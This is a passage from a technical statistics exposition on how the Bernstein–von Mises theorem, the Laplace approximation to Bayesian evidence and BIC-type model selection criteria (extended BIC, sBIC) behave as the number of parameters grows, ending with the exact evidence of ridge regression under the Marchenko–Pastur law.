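For exponential families, statisticians already knew that the maximum-likelihood estimate is approximately normal when d²/n → 0. The d³/n condition therefore suggested that Bayesian inference needs more data. Katsevich (2024), in *Improved dimension dependence in the Bernstein-von Mises Theorem*, shows that it generally does not. The result covers multinomial data and generalized linear models, in which each outcome depends on a linear combination of features, as in logistic regression. Apart from smaller terms and the effect of the prior, the total variation distance is at most of order

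δ₃ · d/√n,

where δ₃ measures the third derivative of the expected log-likelihood relative to its second derivative.

The improvement comes from treating the cubic term more carefully. In the rescaled coordinates z, the log posterior near its peak is −½|z|² − (1/6) T(z, z, z) plus smaller terms, where T is the array of third derivatives. The largest value of T on unit vectors is about δ₃/√n. Since |z| is about √d, the cubic term can be as large as δ₃√(d³/n). Spokoiny's proof needs the log-likelihood to be close to quadratic everywhere within that radius, so this maximum must be small.

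Total variation only requires the cubic term to be small for typical draws. Katsevich (2023), in *Tight Bounds on the Laplace Approximation Accuracy in High Dimensions*, computes its mean square for a standard Gaussian z exactly:

E[T(z, z, z)²] = 6 Σ T_ijk² + 9 Σ_i (Σ_j T_ijj)².

Each of the two sums is at most d²δ₃²/n, so the typical size of the cubic term is at most of order δ₃ d/√n.

The cubic z_1|z|²/√n shows how far the maximum can exceed the typical size. At radius √d its maximum is √(d³/n), which it reaches only if z points along the first axis. A random draw has z_1 of order 1 and |z|² close to d, so the typical size is d/√n. With a million observations and 1,000 parameters, the maximum is about 32 and the typical size about 1. Logistic regression with Gaussian features has a cubic term much like this one, with the first axis along the true coefficient vector. Each of the other d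 − 1 directions adds a small multiple of z_1, and these contributions all have the same sign.

Logistic regression therefore also gives a lower bound. Katsevich proves that the error is at least a constant times d/√n for an idealized posterior, in which the log-likelihood is replaced by its average over possible data. For posteriors from simulated data, the leading error term did not shrink as d increased with n = 2d², but with n = d^2.5 it fell as d^(−0.28), close to the predicted d^(−0.25). Katsevich (2024), in *The Laplace approximation accuracy in high dimensions*, proves the same lower bound for a wider family of idealized examples and concludes that d²/n → 0 is necessary in general.

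These lower bounds apply to the Laplace approximation, a Gaussian centred at the posterior's peak with the curvature found there. The Gaussian in the Bernstein–von Mises theorem takes its curvature from the true parameter, and Katsevich leaves open whether the theorem itself needs d²/n → 0. In the Poisson model, it does when every true rate is 1 instead of 1/d. Each group then has about n/d events, and the average log-rate is off by d/(2√n) standard deviations, which vanishes only if d²/n → 0.

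The Gaussian approximation gives some probabilities with an error smaller than the total variation distance. The cubic term changes sign when z does, so its leading effect cancels on any set symmetric about the peak. For such sets, including the usual ellipsoidal credible sets, Katsevich finds an error of order d²/n instead of d/√n when the model-dependent factors stay bounded.

### Why the two thresholds do not conflict

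In the Panov–Spokoiny example, the Gaussian approximation can fail even when d is far below √n. This is consistent with the later theorem because δ₃ depends on the model and can grow with d. When every rate is 1/d, δ₃ is about d, so the bound becomes d²/√n and the theorem guarantees the approximation only when n is much larger than d⁴. That condition is stricter than necessary, since the approximation for the average log-rate already works when d³/n → 0. The parameter count alone does not determine whether the approximation holds, because the rates also matter. A group with a rate of 1/d supplies d times fewer events than a group with a rate of 1, so its log-rate is harder to learn from the same number of observations.

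Multinomial data behave similarly, with δ₃ equal to one over the square root of the smallest outcome probability. With d + 1 possible outcomes, that probability is at most 1/(d + 1), so δ₃ is at least √d and the bound requires n to be much larger than d³.

| Model | Condition that suffices | Scale of d at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, Gaussian noise, weak prior | d/n → 0 | 1,000,000 |
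| Logistic regression, Gaussian features, weak prior | d²/n → 0 | 1,000 |
| Multinomial, outcomes about equally likely, weak prior | d³/n → 0 | 100 |
| Poisson groups with rates 1/d (average log-rate) | d³/n → 0 | 100 |
| Smooth models in general, under Spokoiny's conditions | d³/n → 0 | 100 |

The approximation requires d to be well below the number in the last column. *Online Bernstein-von Mises theorem* (2025) also emphasizes that the critical dimension depends on the model. For example, it cites Yano and Kato's result for linear regression with an unknown error distribution, which requires d² log³ n / n → 0.

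### Exceptions

In linear regression with Gaussian noise of known variance, the log-likelihood is exactly quadratic. Under a flat prior, the posterior is therefore exactly the Gaussian in the theorem if the features determine every coefficient. Other priors can make the posterior differ from this Gaussian. For suitable priors, d/n → 0 is enough for the two to agree asymptotically, a result that Panov and Spokoiny credit to Bontemps (2011). They add that their condition on Gaussian priors matches Johnstone's (2010).

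The condition on the prior matters even in the first Gaussian example, where each observation is the parameter vector plus noise and the truth is drawn from the prior. If each coordinate has prior variance 1, the prior shifts the posterior's centre away from ŵ by about √(d/n) standard deviations. If the prior variance is 1/d, the shift is about d/√n standard deviations when d is well below n. With a million observations and 1,000 parameters, the shifts are about 0.03 and 1 standard deviations. Under the tighter prior the posterior is exactly Gaussian at every n and d, but it approaches the theorem's Gaussian only if d²/n → 0.

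Sparse models can have more parameters than observations if only a few true coefficients are nonzero. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for sparse generalized linear models* (2026) proves that the posterior approaches a Gaussian on the s nonzero, or active, coefficients and puts all its mass at zero on the rest. The proof first approximates the posterior given the correct active set, then bounds the total probability of all incorrect sets. The data must therefore be sufficient to identify the active coefficients; otherwise, the posterior can be a mixture of Gaussians, one for each plausible set. If s grows with n, the theorem needs an extra condition. This condition holds for logistic and Poisson regression when the features are spread out enough, but it remains an assumption for Gamma and negative-binomial regression.

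A third approach is to consider only a few combinations of the parameters. Semiparametric Bernstein-von Mises theorems cover this case, and *Semiparametric Bernstein-von Mises theorems from Stein's method* (2026) gives error bounds at finite n. When the paper's main condition holds only in the region where the posterior concentrates, the proof uses a smooth cutoff to ignore the rest, which requires two further conditions.

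However, the Gaussian approximation can fail even for a low-dimensional quantity. The average log-rate in the Poisson example is a single number, but its posterior departs from the theorem once d reaches n^(1/3). The posterior of any one log-rate in the same model is off by only d/(2√n) standard deviations, so it agrees with the theorem until d approaches √n. Even if every such marginal is Gaussian, the free energy also depends on the posterior's volume in all the other directions.

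### Two separate obstacles for neural networks

An overparameterized network has too many parameters to meet any of the general conditions. With a million weights, d²/n is small only if n is far above 10^12, and d³/n is small only if n is far above 10^18. Once d exceeds n, even a logistic regression generally has no unique best fit. Its information matrix, computed from the observed features, is a sum of n rank-one matrices, so it cannot be inverted, and the likelihood is constant along at least d − n directions.

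The other obstacle is a singular Fisher matrix, which can occur in a model of any size. All these general theorems assume that the Fisher matrix is invertible at the true parameter, because the limiting covariance is its inverse divided by n. The earlier two-parameter network a·tanh(bx) has a singular Fisher matrix when the true output is zero, and its posterior concentrates around the crossing lines a = 0 and b = 0 however large n becomes.

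## How accurate the Laplace approximation to the evidence is in high dimension

Because the evidence is a single integral, an approximation to it can be accurate even when the posterior is not Gaussian. For regular models, a few correction terms extend Laplace's approximation from d well below √n to d as large as any power of n below 1, such as n^0.9. These corrections are all calculated from one non-degenerate peak, which a neural network's posterior generally lacks.

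### The terms that BIC drops

Let ŵ now be the parameter at which the posterior density is highest, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of L_n(w) − (1/n) log φ(w) at ŵ. Laplace's approximation to the free energy is

F_n ≈ nL_n(ŵ) + (d/2) log(n/2π) + ½ log det H − log φ(ŵ).

BIC keeps nL_n(ŵ) and the penalty (d/2) log n. It drops the determinant and prior density terms and −(d/2) log 2π, which stay bounded as n grows with d fixed. But log det H is a sum of d logarithms, and the log prior is usually a sum of d terms, so in a large model the dropped terms can be as large as the penalty.

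This is why (d/2) log n was about ten times too large in the first Gaussian example, where the prior variance was 1/d and n = d = 1,000. The prior density contributes −(d/2) log d, which cancels (d/2) log n because n = d. The true complexity term, 347 nats, comes from the determinant.

How much error is tolerable depends on the models being compared. If two models have equal prior probability, their posterior odds equal the ratio of their evidences. An error of 0.04 nats in one model's free energy therefore changes the odds by 4%, an error of 1 nat by a factor of 2.7, and an error of 4 nats by a factor of 55. Only the difference between the two models' errors matters, so a large error is harmless if both models share it, but this is unlikely when they have very different numbers of parameters.

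### An expansion in powers of d²/n

Early estimates of the error were pessimistic. In 1995 Shun and McCullagh used formal expansions to suggest a relative error in the evidence of order d⁶/n for general models and d³/n for linear exponential families, and they doubted that useful general theorems were feasible. In *Laplace and Saddlepoint Approximations in High Dimensions* (2021), Tang and Reid proved a rate of d⁴/n under mild assumptions and d³/n under stronger ones. For logistic regression with all true coefficients zero, they got d² log n/n, because the third derivative of the log-likelihood is zero when both outcomes have probability ½.

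Katsevich (2024), in *The Laplace asymptotic expansion in high dimensions*, shows that d²/n is the right scale much more widely. The evidence equals Laplace's value times a series,

1 + a_1/n + a_2/n² + …,

whose coefficients are the same ones that appear when d is fixed. The k-th term is at most of order (d²/n)^k, multiplied by a factor that depends on the derivatives of the loss near its minimum. That factor can grow with d, in which case n has to be larger still. It stays bounded for logistic regression with Gaussian features and d² ≤ n, if one averages the log-likelihood over the possible outcomes. Shun and McCullagh had expected d³/n for such models. As Katsevich points out, they counted the terms in a sum, and such a count need not give the size of the sum.

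### A quartic example

The rate cannot be improved in general. Take the exponent nf(x) with

f(x) = ½|x|² + |x|⁴/24.

Rescaling x by √n shows that the ratio of the integral to its Laplace approximation is the average of exp(−|Z|⁴/(24n)), where Z is a standard Gaussian vector in d dimensions. Expanding the exponential gives the series term by term. Since |Z|² is close to d, the k-th term is close to (−d²/(24n))^k / k!, which is of order (d²/n)^k.

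At n = 10,000 and d = 1,000 the series starts

1 − 4.2 + 8.8 − 12.4 + 13.3 − …

The true ratio is 0.016. Stopping after three corrections gives −6.8, although the integral of a positive function cannot be negative.

### Why the logarithm behaves better

Almost all of that trouble comes from writing e^(−4.1) as a power series. If we expand the logarithm of the ratio instead, we get

−E|Z|⁴/(24n) + Var(|Z|⁴)/(1152n²) − … = −d(d + 2)/(24n) + d(d + 2)(d + 3)/(144n²) − …

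The second coefficient of the original series contains the mean square of |Z|⁴, which is about d⁴. Taking the logarithm replaces this mean square with the variance, which is about 8d³ because |Z|⁴ varies little around its mean in high dimension. The second correction is therefore about d³/(144n²) instead of a multiple of d⁴/n². Later corrections involve higher cumulants, the combinations of moments that add when independent variables are summed, which are also much smaller than the moments.

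Katsevich and Katsevich (2026), in *High-dimensional Laplace asymptotics up to the concentration threshold*, prove that adding correction terms to Laplace's approximation keeps it accurate in higher dimension. Under their assumptions, with d parameters and n data points, the k-th correction to the log evidence is at most of order d^(k+1)/n^k. After L − 1 corrections the remainder is of order d^(L+1)/n^L, apart from logarithmic factors when d is very small. For the remainder to be small, d must be well below n^(1/2) with Laplace's approximation alone (L = 1), n^(2/3) with one correction, and n^(10/11) with nine.

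Their first correction has an explicit form. In coordinates where the minimum is at 0 and H is the identity, with the prior included in f, it is 1/n times

(1/12) Σ f_ijk² + (1/8) Σ_i (Σ_j f_ijj)² − (1/8) Σ_ij f_iijj,

where the subscripts denote derivatives at the minimum. The third derivatives always raise the evidence. The fourth derivatives lower it if the loss rises faster than a parabola, as in the quartic example.

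Physicists had long used the same corrections without bounding the remainder, since cumulants give the coefficients easily but are little help with such a bound. Katsevich and Katsevich bound the remainder by changing to a variable t in which f is quadratic up to terms of order |t|^(2L+2). Since |t|² is about d/n where the integral has its mass, n|t|^(2L+2) is about d^(L+1)/n^L, which is the size of the remainder. The change of variables introduces a Jacobian, but its logarithm is proportional to d, not n, so it perturbs the quadratic exponent only by a relative amount d/n. Each further change of variables reduces the exponent's cubic and higher terms by a factor of d/n, until only a Gaussian integral remains.

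### Where the corrections stop helping

For the quartic example one can compute the exact answer too, because the integral depends only on |x|. At n = 10,000, the corrections to the log evidence in nats are:

| d | First | Second | Third | Exact total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.04 | +0.00007 | about −0.0000002 | −0.04 |
| 1,000 | −4.2 | +0.07 | −0.002 | −4.1 |
| 10,000 | −417 | +69 | −19 | −362 |

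With 100 parameters, Laplace's approximation needs no correction. With 1,000, it overstates the evidence by a factor of about 60, and one correction removes nearly all the error. With 10,000, three corrections still leave an error of 5 nats.

Each extra correction also extends the usable range of d by a smaller factor than the one before. At this n, the first correction reaches 1 nat at d ≈ 490, the second at about 2,400, the third at about 4,800 and the fourth at about 6,800.

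When d = n, every correction to the Laplace approximation is proportional to d. In this example, the corrections shrink fast enough that five of them bring the error below 1 nat at d = n = 10,000, but the same five leave an error of about 80 nats at d = n = 1,000,000. Once d exceeds 1.5n, the parts of the corrections that are proportional to d eventually grow from one correction to the next, and adding more corrections makes the approximation worse.

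The quartic is a favourable case, since a polynomial's derivatives at 0 determine it everywhere. In general, the derivatives of f at the minimum don't determine its values elsewhere, which limits what the expansion can capture. At n = d = 10,000, the mass of the quartic integral lies about 0.93 from the minimum. If we smoothly change f only beyond a distance of 0.5, the derivatives at the minimum stay the same, and so does every correction, but the log evidence can change by an amount proportional to d. If d/n → 0, the mass moves inside any fixed distance and such a change stops mattering, provided f still grows fast enough far away. So d/n → 0 is the natural limit for any expansion around one point, and results for d proportional to n need other methods.

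The Laplace approximation is sometimes more accurate than d alone would imply. *Dimension free non-asymptotic bounds on the accuracy of high dimensional Laplace approximation* (2022), for example, bounds the error of the Gaussian approximation to the posterior in terms of an effective dimension, which can be far smaller than d when the prior determines most directions.

### What the theorem assumes

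Katsevich and Katsevich require a unique minimum at which H is invertible. In the coordinates where H is the identity, the derivatives of f up to order 2L + 2 must also stay bounded as d and n grow. The quartic example meets these conditions at every d, but ordinary statistical models may not.

The paper's application is an idealized logistic regression, for which it adds the first correction to Laplace's formula, with a remainder of order d³/n². It calls the uncorrected formula BIC, although the formula keeps the determinant. It assumes that the feature vectors have bounded length and that the smallest eigenvalue of their average outer product stays above a positive constant. But the d eigenvalues of that matrix sum to the average squared length of the feature vectors, so under these two assumptions d cannot exceed a fixed constant.

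Gaussian features avoid the ceiling because their length grows like √d, but they violate the condition on the derivatives. The corrected formula needs a bounded sixth derivative, and Katsevich's bound for Gaussian features is of order 1 + d³/n, which stays bounded only for d up to about n^(1/3). The earlier theorem lets the higher derivatives grow and covers d up to order √n, so neither theorem covers logistic regression with Gaussian features beyond that. Katsevich and Katsevich suspect, but do not prove, that their condition is stricter than necessary.

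Neural networks violate the assumptions more seriously. Swapping two hidden units leaves the output unchanged, so a typical minimum has many copies. If the copies are separate, one can expand around one of them and multiply the result by the number of copies. Continuous symmetries are harder to handle because they make the best parameters form curves and surfaces, along which the second derivative of the loss is zero. For example, in a network of rectified linear units, the output stays the same if a unit's incoming weights and bias are multiplied by any positive number and its outgoing weights are divided by the same number.

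A Gaussian prior can make the minimum unique and H invertible, but the Laplace expansion can still fail. An example is the two-parameter model with K = a²b² and a standard Gaussian prior on a and b. The only minimum of nK minus the log prior is at the origin, where H is 1/n times the identity. Laplace's approximation gives exactly 0 for the log of ∫ exp(−nK) φ dw. At n = 10,000, the true value is −3.4 nats, and the first correction is −10,000. Rescaling the coordinates to make H the identity multiplies the fourth derivative by n², so that derivative grows without bound as n increases.

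### What a singular version would have to prove

A singular version would have to expand around the whole set of best parameters. In the easiest case, K depends on only r of the d coordinates and is regular in those. Integrating out the other d − r coordinates then leaves a regular integral in r dimensions, and the learning coefficient is r/2. If this integral meets the conditions of Katsevich and Katsevich's expansion, the expansion applies with r in place of d, even when d exceeds n.

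The flat directions rarely separate so cleanly. For K = a²b², Laplace's method in the a direction gives √(π/n)/|b| at a point on the line a = 0 with b ≠ 0. The integral of this over b diverges at b = 0, where the two lines of minima cross. The approximation is valid only for |b| above about 1/√n, and cutting the integral off there recovers the order log n/√n given earlier. The log n factor, which marks the singularity, comes from this cutoff.

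A useful theorem for growing d would have to control such regions uniformly. It would also have to identify the constant term that follows λ log n and (m − 1) log log n, since this term can grow like d log d, as it did for the earlier product of d squares. Finally, it would have to bound the remainder by an explicit function of d and n, including the effect of sampling noise over the whole set of best parameters.

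No such theorem appears to have been published. The closest result is the two-sided bound that Bhattacharya and colleagues proved for products of powers, but they do not control how its constants depend on d. Wang and Yang give explicit constants, but for an upper bound on prediction error, which cannot determine the evidence.

The standard approximations for singular models have the same gap, because their error rates describe a model of fixed size as n grows. *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2019) compares their accuracy. Watanabe's criterion WBIC, which estimates the free energy by sampling, has an error of order √(log n) in singular models. Drton and Plummer's sBIC has a bounded error, but only in models whose λ and m are known.

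## Why BIC selects the wrong model when there are many candidate parameters

When the list of candidate models and the size of each model stay fixed as n grows, BIC is often consistent, meaning that the probability that it picks the smallest model containing the true distribution tends to one. With many candidate parameters, it can fail in two unrelated ways. It can misestimate the evidence of a single large model, which leads it to reject real effects in the examples below. It also doesn't account for the number of models being compared, which leads it to accept false effects in those examples.

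### Many group means, few observations of each

Suppose the data consist of d groups with r observations each, so n = dr. Each observation is its group's mean plus standard Gaussian noise. The small model sets every mean to zero, and the large model leaves all d means free. *Approximations and consistency of Bayes factors as model dimension grows* (Berger, Ghosh and Mukhopadhyay, 2003) traces this kind of example to Stone, who showed in 1979 that BIC can be inconsistent.

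Let c be the average of the squared sample means. Fitting all the means raises the log-likelihood by (d/2)rc. If the true means have average square τ², then c is close to τ² + 1/r for large d, and the gain is about (d/2)(1 + rτ²). BIC's penalty is (d/2) log(dr), so BIC picks the large model only if

1 + rτ² > log(dr).

The right side grows with d, while the left side stays fixed. With enough groups, BIC therefore selects the model in which every mean is zero, however large the true means are. With r = 2 and τ² = 4, this happens at about 4,050 groups, even though a typical true mean is 2.8 standard errors from zero.

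The exact calculation is short. Give each mean an independent Gaussian prior with variance V. The log Bayes factor, which is the log of the large model's evidence divided by the small model's, is

(d/2) [rc · rV/(1 + rV) − log(1 + rV)].

The penalty per mean depends on r, the number of observations informative about that mean, whereas BIC uses n, the total number of observations. Laplace's approximation is exact here, but BIC drops its determinant term. The curvature for each mean is about r/n = 1/d, so half the log determinant is about −(d/2) log d, which cancels most of BIC's penalty.

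Using r, the number of observations per group, as the sample size in BIC does not always help. In *Prior-based Bayesian Information Criterion (PBIC)*, Bayarri, Berger and colleagues (2017) point out that with r = 2 the penalty is (d/2) log 2. If every true mean is zero, the gain from fitting noise is about d/2, which is larger than the penalty, so BIC wrongly selects the large model. When r is at least 3, log r exceeds 1 and this error disappears.

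Berger and colleagues instead use a multivariate Cauchy prior, which is equivalent to a Gaussian prior with one unknown variance V shared by all the means. With many groups, the data determine V well. The best value is V = c − 1/r, if that is positive, and the log Bayes factor becomes about (d/2)[rc − 1 − log(rc)]. Subtracting ½ log d, roughly the cost of estimating V, reproduces the values of their corrected criterion, GBIC. Dutta, Bogdan and Ghosh (2015), in *Model Selection and Multiple Testing*, reprint a comparison whose numbers match 50 groups of two observations:

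| c | Exact log Bayes factor | BIC | GBIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −3.8 | −90.1 | −2.0 |
| 1.0 | 6.0 | −65.1 | 5.7 |
| 1.5 | 20.8 | −40.1 | 20.6 |
| 2.0 | 38.5 | −15.1 | 38.4 |
| 10.0 | 397.4 | 384.9 | 398.2 |

If all the means are zero, c is about 0.5, and both criteria agree with the exact answer. At c = 2, the exact odds are 5 × 10^16 to 1 in favour of the large model, but BIC gives odds of almost 4 million to 1 against it. BIC and the exact calculation favour different models when c is between about 0.7 and 2.3.

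An exact Bayes factor can be inconsistent too, if its prior rules out small effects. With r = 1 and V = 1, the formula above favours the large model only if τ² > 2 log 2 − 1, or about 0.39. Berger and colleagues proved that the Bayes factor is consistent for every positive τ² if the prior on V extends down to zero. If the prior allows only variances of at least 1, the Bayes factor misses small effects. Dutta and colleagues showed that, for this family of priors, the Bayes factor always finds the right model when the means come from the prior.

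*Consistency of Objective Bayes Factors as the Model Dimension Grows* (Moreno, Girón and Casella, 2010) compares a small regression with a larger one that contains it. Let δ be the variance that the extra predictors explain, divided by the noise variance. If d is proportional to n, the larger model's gain in log-likelihood grows like n, but BIC's penalty grows like n log n, so BIC eventually rejects the larger model even when it is true. If d grows like n^b with b < 1, BIC is consistent as long as δ does not shrink to zero, but it may select the right model only when n is enormous. With δ = 1 and d = n^0.9, BIC wrongly picks the small model at every n from 100 to about 3.5 × 10^17.

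Moreno and colleagues also study an exact Bayes factor under a standard default prior. When d is proportional to n, this Bayes factor misses only weak effects. For example, with ten observations per parameter and a small model of fixed size, it selects the larger model if δ is above 0.18.

The mismatch between n and the information about a parameter can occur even in a model with one parameter. In an example by Findley, cited by Bayarri and colleagues, observation i equals θ/√i plus standard Gaussian noise. The total information about θ is the sum of 1/i, or about log n. Fitting θ raises the log-likelihood by about ½θ² log n, while the BIC penalty is ½ log n. If θ is nonzero but between −1 and 1, BIC selects the model with θ = 0 however much data there is.

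### A thousand useless predictors

When there are many candidate models, BIC can select the wrong one even if it estimates the evidence of every relevant model accurately. Suppose there are n = 1,000 observations and d = 1,000 candidate predictors, none of which affects the outcome. The noise variance is known and the predictors are orthogonal, so we can judge each predictor separately. Adding predictor j raises the log-likelihood by z_j²/2, where z_j is its estimated coefficient divided by the standard error. BIC's penalty rises by ½ log n, so BIC accepts the predictor if z_j² > log n = 6.91, or |z_j| > 2.63. Each z_j is a standard Gaussian and exceeds this threshold in absolute value with probability 0.0086, so BIC accepts an average of 8.6 false predictors.

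An exact calculation would do the same. If the prior on a coefficient carries as much information as one observation, the exact Bayes factor favours including the predictor when z_j² > 6.92, almost the same threshold as BIC's. The problem is the prior over models, because BIC treats the 2^1000 subsets of predictors as equally probable in advance. Nearly all these subsets contain between 450 and 550 predictors, so this seemingly neutral prior makes it almost certain that about half the predictors matter.

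Chen and Chen (2008), in *Extended Bayesian information criteria for model selection with large model spaces*, call ordinary BIC "too liberal" when there are many models. For a model with k of the d predictors, their extended BIC is

nL_n(ŵ) + (k/2) log n + γ log C(d, k),

where C(d, k) is the number of subsets of size k and γ is between 0 and 1. The last term is minus the log of a prior probability proportional to C(d, k)^(−γ). With γ = 0 this is ordinary BIC. With γ = 1 every model size has the same total probability, which the subsets of that size share equally. The empty model then has d times the prior probability of any one-predictor model, so the first predictor has to raise the log-likelihood by an extra log d.

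In the example, the threshold for z_j² becomes log n + 2 log d = 20.7, so |z_j| must exceed 4.55. A false predictor exceeds this with probability 5.3 × 10^(−6), so the extended BIC accepts about 0.005 false predictors on average.

The higher threshold also rejects more real effects. If a predictor's true coefficient is 3.8 standard errors from zero, ordinary BIC selects it 88% of the time and the extended version 23% of the time. Which rule is better depends on how many effects are likely to be real, and the prior over models encodes that expectation.

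The new term, log C(d, k), is also a complexity term in the usual sense. It is the penalty for not knowing which parameters are nonzero, while (k/2) log n is the penalty for not knowing their values. For ten predictors out of 1,000, the first penalty is 53.9 nats and the second is 34.5.

### When the extended BIC is consistent

One can read off how large γ has to be from the tail of the Gaussian distribution. For a large threshold t, the probability that z² > t is about √(2/(πt)) e^(−t/2). With t = log n + 2γ log d, the expected number of false predictors is therefore of order d^(1−γ)/√n, up to a logarithmic factor. If d = n^κ, this tends to zero when

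γ > 1 − 1/(2κ).

*A Survey of Tuning Parameter Selection for High-dimensional Regression* (2019) gives the same condition for Chen and Chen's consistency theorem. Ordinary BIC has γ = 0, which meets the condition only if d grows more slowly than √n. When d = n, γ must be above ½, and γ = 1 is enough when d grows as any power of n.

The theorem also assumes sparsity, meaning that the true model has few predictors, and the criterion compares only models up to some maximum size. *Bayesian model choice and information criteria in sparse generalized linear models* (2011) proves a version for generalized linear models under such a limit. Luo and Chen (2011), in *Extended BIC for linear regression models with diverging number of relevant features*, let the number of relevant predictors grow with n but still assume that only a small fraction of the candidates are relevant. None of these results covers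 a model in which most parameters matter.

Less noise cannot substitute for more data either. *Robust Information Criterion for Model Selection in Sparse High-Dimensional Linear Regression Models* (2022) notes that the extended BIC is inconsistent if n stays fixed while the noise variance tends to zero. A useless predictor reduces the residual variance by the same proportion at every noise level, so the criterion remains just as likely to select it.

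### Laplace's approximation for every sparse model at once

To justify the extended BIC as a Bayesian method, one needs approximations to the evidence that are accurate for all the competing models simultaneously. Barber, Drton and Tan (2015), in *Laplace approximation in high-dimensional Bayesian regression*, prove this for generalized linear models such as logistic regression. They consider all models with at most s of the d predictors, of which there are roughly d^s. With high probability, the relative error of Laplace's approximation is at most a constant times

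√(k³ log³ n / n)

for every such model, where k is the number of predictors it uses. The theorem requires n to be at least a constant times s³ multiplied by the larger of log d and log³ n.

The total number of candidates, d, therefore affects the bound only through its logarithm. With a million observations, log³ n is about 2,600, so log d is larger only if d exceeds e^2600. The number of predictors in each model, k, matters much more. Ignoring the unknown constant, the bound at this n is 0.27 for three predictors and 1.6 for ten, so it gives no useful guarantee for ten. The k³ factor may be pessimistic, as Spokoiny's d³/n condition was for many models.

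Barber and colleagues assume that the true coefficients are bounded and that no set of up to 2s predictors is close to collinear. The second assumption can hold when d exceeds n, but only because each model uses few of the predictors. Their simulation used logistic regression with 50 to 100 observations, half as many candidate predictors as observations, and at most three predictors per model. The largest error over all models fell as n grew, even though the number of models rose to about 21,000.

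They then multiply the evidence by the prior C(d, k)^(−γ) and prove that the most probable model is the true one with probability tending to one. The maximum size s can grow like n^ψ with ψ < 1/3, provided the smallest true coefficient does not shrink too fast and γ > 1 − (1 − 2ψ)/(2(κ − ψ)). Setting ψ = 0 gives the earlier condition on γ. The 2026 expansion by Katsevich and Katsevich covers much larger models, with d close to n, but it treats the evidence of one model at a time and does not specify a prior over models.

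### Why singular BIC does not solve either problem

In a singular model, BIC also has the wrong coefficient of log n. Replacing d/2 with λ is hard because λ depends on the true distribution. For example, reduced-rank regression predicts several outcomes using a coefficient matrix of limited rank. With five outcomes and three predictors, the rank-3 model has λ = 15/2 if the true matrix has rank 3, but λ = 9/2 if the true matrix is zero. Calculating λ therefore requires knowing the true rank, which is what λ was needed to choose.

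Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, avoid the circularity by averaging. For each model, they approximate the evidence once per submodel, assuming each time that the truth is a typical member of that submodel. They then weight these values by the submodels' posterior probabilities. Because those probabilities depend on the approximate evidences, this gives a system of equations. They solve it from the smallest model upward, and each step is a quadratic equation with one positive root. The log of the solution is the singular BIC, or sBIC.

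In simulations with 300 observations and a 10 × 15 coefficient matrix of rank 5, sBIC usually found the correct rank, while BIC nearly always chose 3 or 4. With 1,000 observations, both were almost always right.

However, the group-means and useless-predictor examples involve only regular models, where λ is d/2 and Drton and Plummer show that sBIC equals BIC. It therefore gives the same −15.1 for the 50 group means at c = 2 and accepts the same 8.6 false predictors. In singular models its penalty is never larger than BIC's, so λ cannot make sBIC stricter when there are many candidates. Drton and Plummer do allow a non-uniform prior over models, which could account for the number of candidates independently of λ.

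Using the correct λ does not make the approximation to a large model's evidence accurate either. sBIC drops a remainder that is bounded when d is fixed but was as important as the leading term in the group-means example. Drton and Plummer's consistency theorem assumes a finite list of models and a fixed true distribution, so it does not cover growing d.

sBIC also needs the value of λ, or at least a bound on it, for every pair of model and submodel. *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (2025) begins to derive these values for factor analysis, which explains the correlations among observed variables by a few hidden factors. Meanwhile, *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection* (2026) proves that, under explicit assumptions, ordinary BIC selects the smallest best-fitting factor model once n is large enough. It does so even though its penalty is wrong for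 the Bayesian evidence, so success at selecting models is not evidence that BIC approximates the free energy.

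## The exact evidence of ridge regression when features and samples grow together

The evidence for linear regression with a Gaussian prior is an exact Gaussian integral at every n and d, so it needs no Laplace expansion. When n and d grow at a fixed ratio α = n/d, random matrix theory gives the limit of this integral in closed form. The complexity term is then proportional to n. With half as many observations as parameters, it can be one-twentieth of (d/2) log n.

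### A determinant and a data-fit term

Let y = Xw + noise, where X is an n × d matrix of features and the noise has variance 1. Each coefficient has an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance s/d. If the features have variance 1, the signal x·w has variance s, so s is the signal-to-noise ratio. The most probable w minimizes |y − Xw|² + (d/s)|w|², which is ridge regression with penalty d/s.

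Given X, the vector y is a sum of two Gaussians, so it is Gaussian too, with covariance Σ = I + sXXᵀ/d. The free energy is therefore

F_n = (n/2) log 2π + ½ yᵀΣ⁻¹y + ½ log det(I + sXXᵀ/d).

If the data were generated from the model's own prior and noise level, the model is Bayes-optimal and the data-fit term ½ yᵀΣ⁻¹y averages n/2. The noise contributes the same n/2 to the expected loss at the true coefficients, so the two cancel when that loss is subtracted. The expected complexity term is then exactly the average of ½ log det(I + sXXᵀ/d). With a non-Gaussian prior, the evidence integral no longer reduces to a determinant.

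### The Marchenko–Pastur law

The determinant depends only on the eigenvalues of XXᵀ/d. If the entries of X are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and n and d grow at a fixed ratio α, the histogram of these eigenvalues settles into a fixed curve, the Marchenko–Pastur law. Its density, which Hu and Li (2022), in *Misspecification Analysis of High-Dimensional Random Effects Models for Estimation of Signal-to-Noise Ratios*, write in this form, is

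f(x) = √((b − x)(x − a)) / (2παx), with a = (1 − √α)² and b = (1 + √α)².

If α exceeds 1, a fraction 1 − 1/α of the eigenvalues are zero. The average eigenvalue is always 1. At α = 1/2 the eigenvalues run from 0.09 to 2.91, so the data measure some directions thirty times more precisely than others.

The complexity term per observation tends to ½ ∫ log(1 + sx) f(x) dx. Hodgkinson, van der Heide and colleagues (2022), in *Monotonicity and Double Descent in Uncertainty Estimation with Gaussian Processes*, evaluate this integral in closed form. It is simplest in terms of v, the posterior variance of the signal x·w at a new point x:

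½ [log(1 + v) + (1/α) log(1 + αs/(1 + v)) − v/(1 + v)].

A short argument determines v. The posterior covariance is C = ((d/s)I + XᵀX)⁻¹. Multiplying C by its inverse and taking the trace gives

d = (d/s) tr C + Σ x_iᵀ C x_i.

In high dimension, xᵀCx is close to tr C for a new point x, so v = tr C. For a point x_i already in the data, the posterior has used that observation, which reduces the variance from v to v/(1 + v). Dividing by d gives 1 = v/s + αv/(1 + v), or

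v² + (1 + αs − s)v − s = 0.

The same v gives the generalization error. A Bayesian predicts the next y with a Gaussian of variance 1 + v, while the true distribution has variance 1, and the expected difference in log loss is ½ log(1 + v). Multiplying the closed form by n and then differentiating with respect to n, with d fixed, gives the same answer.

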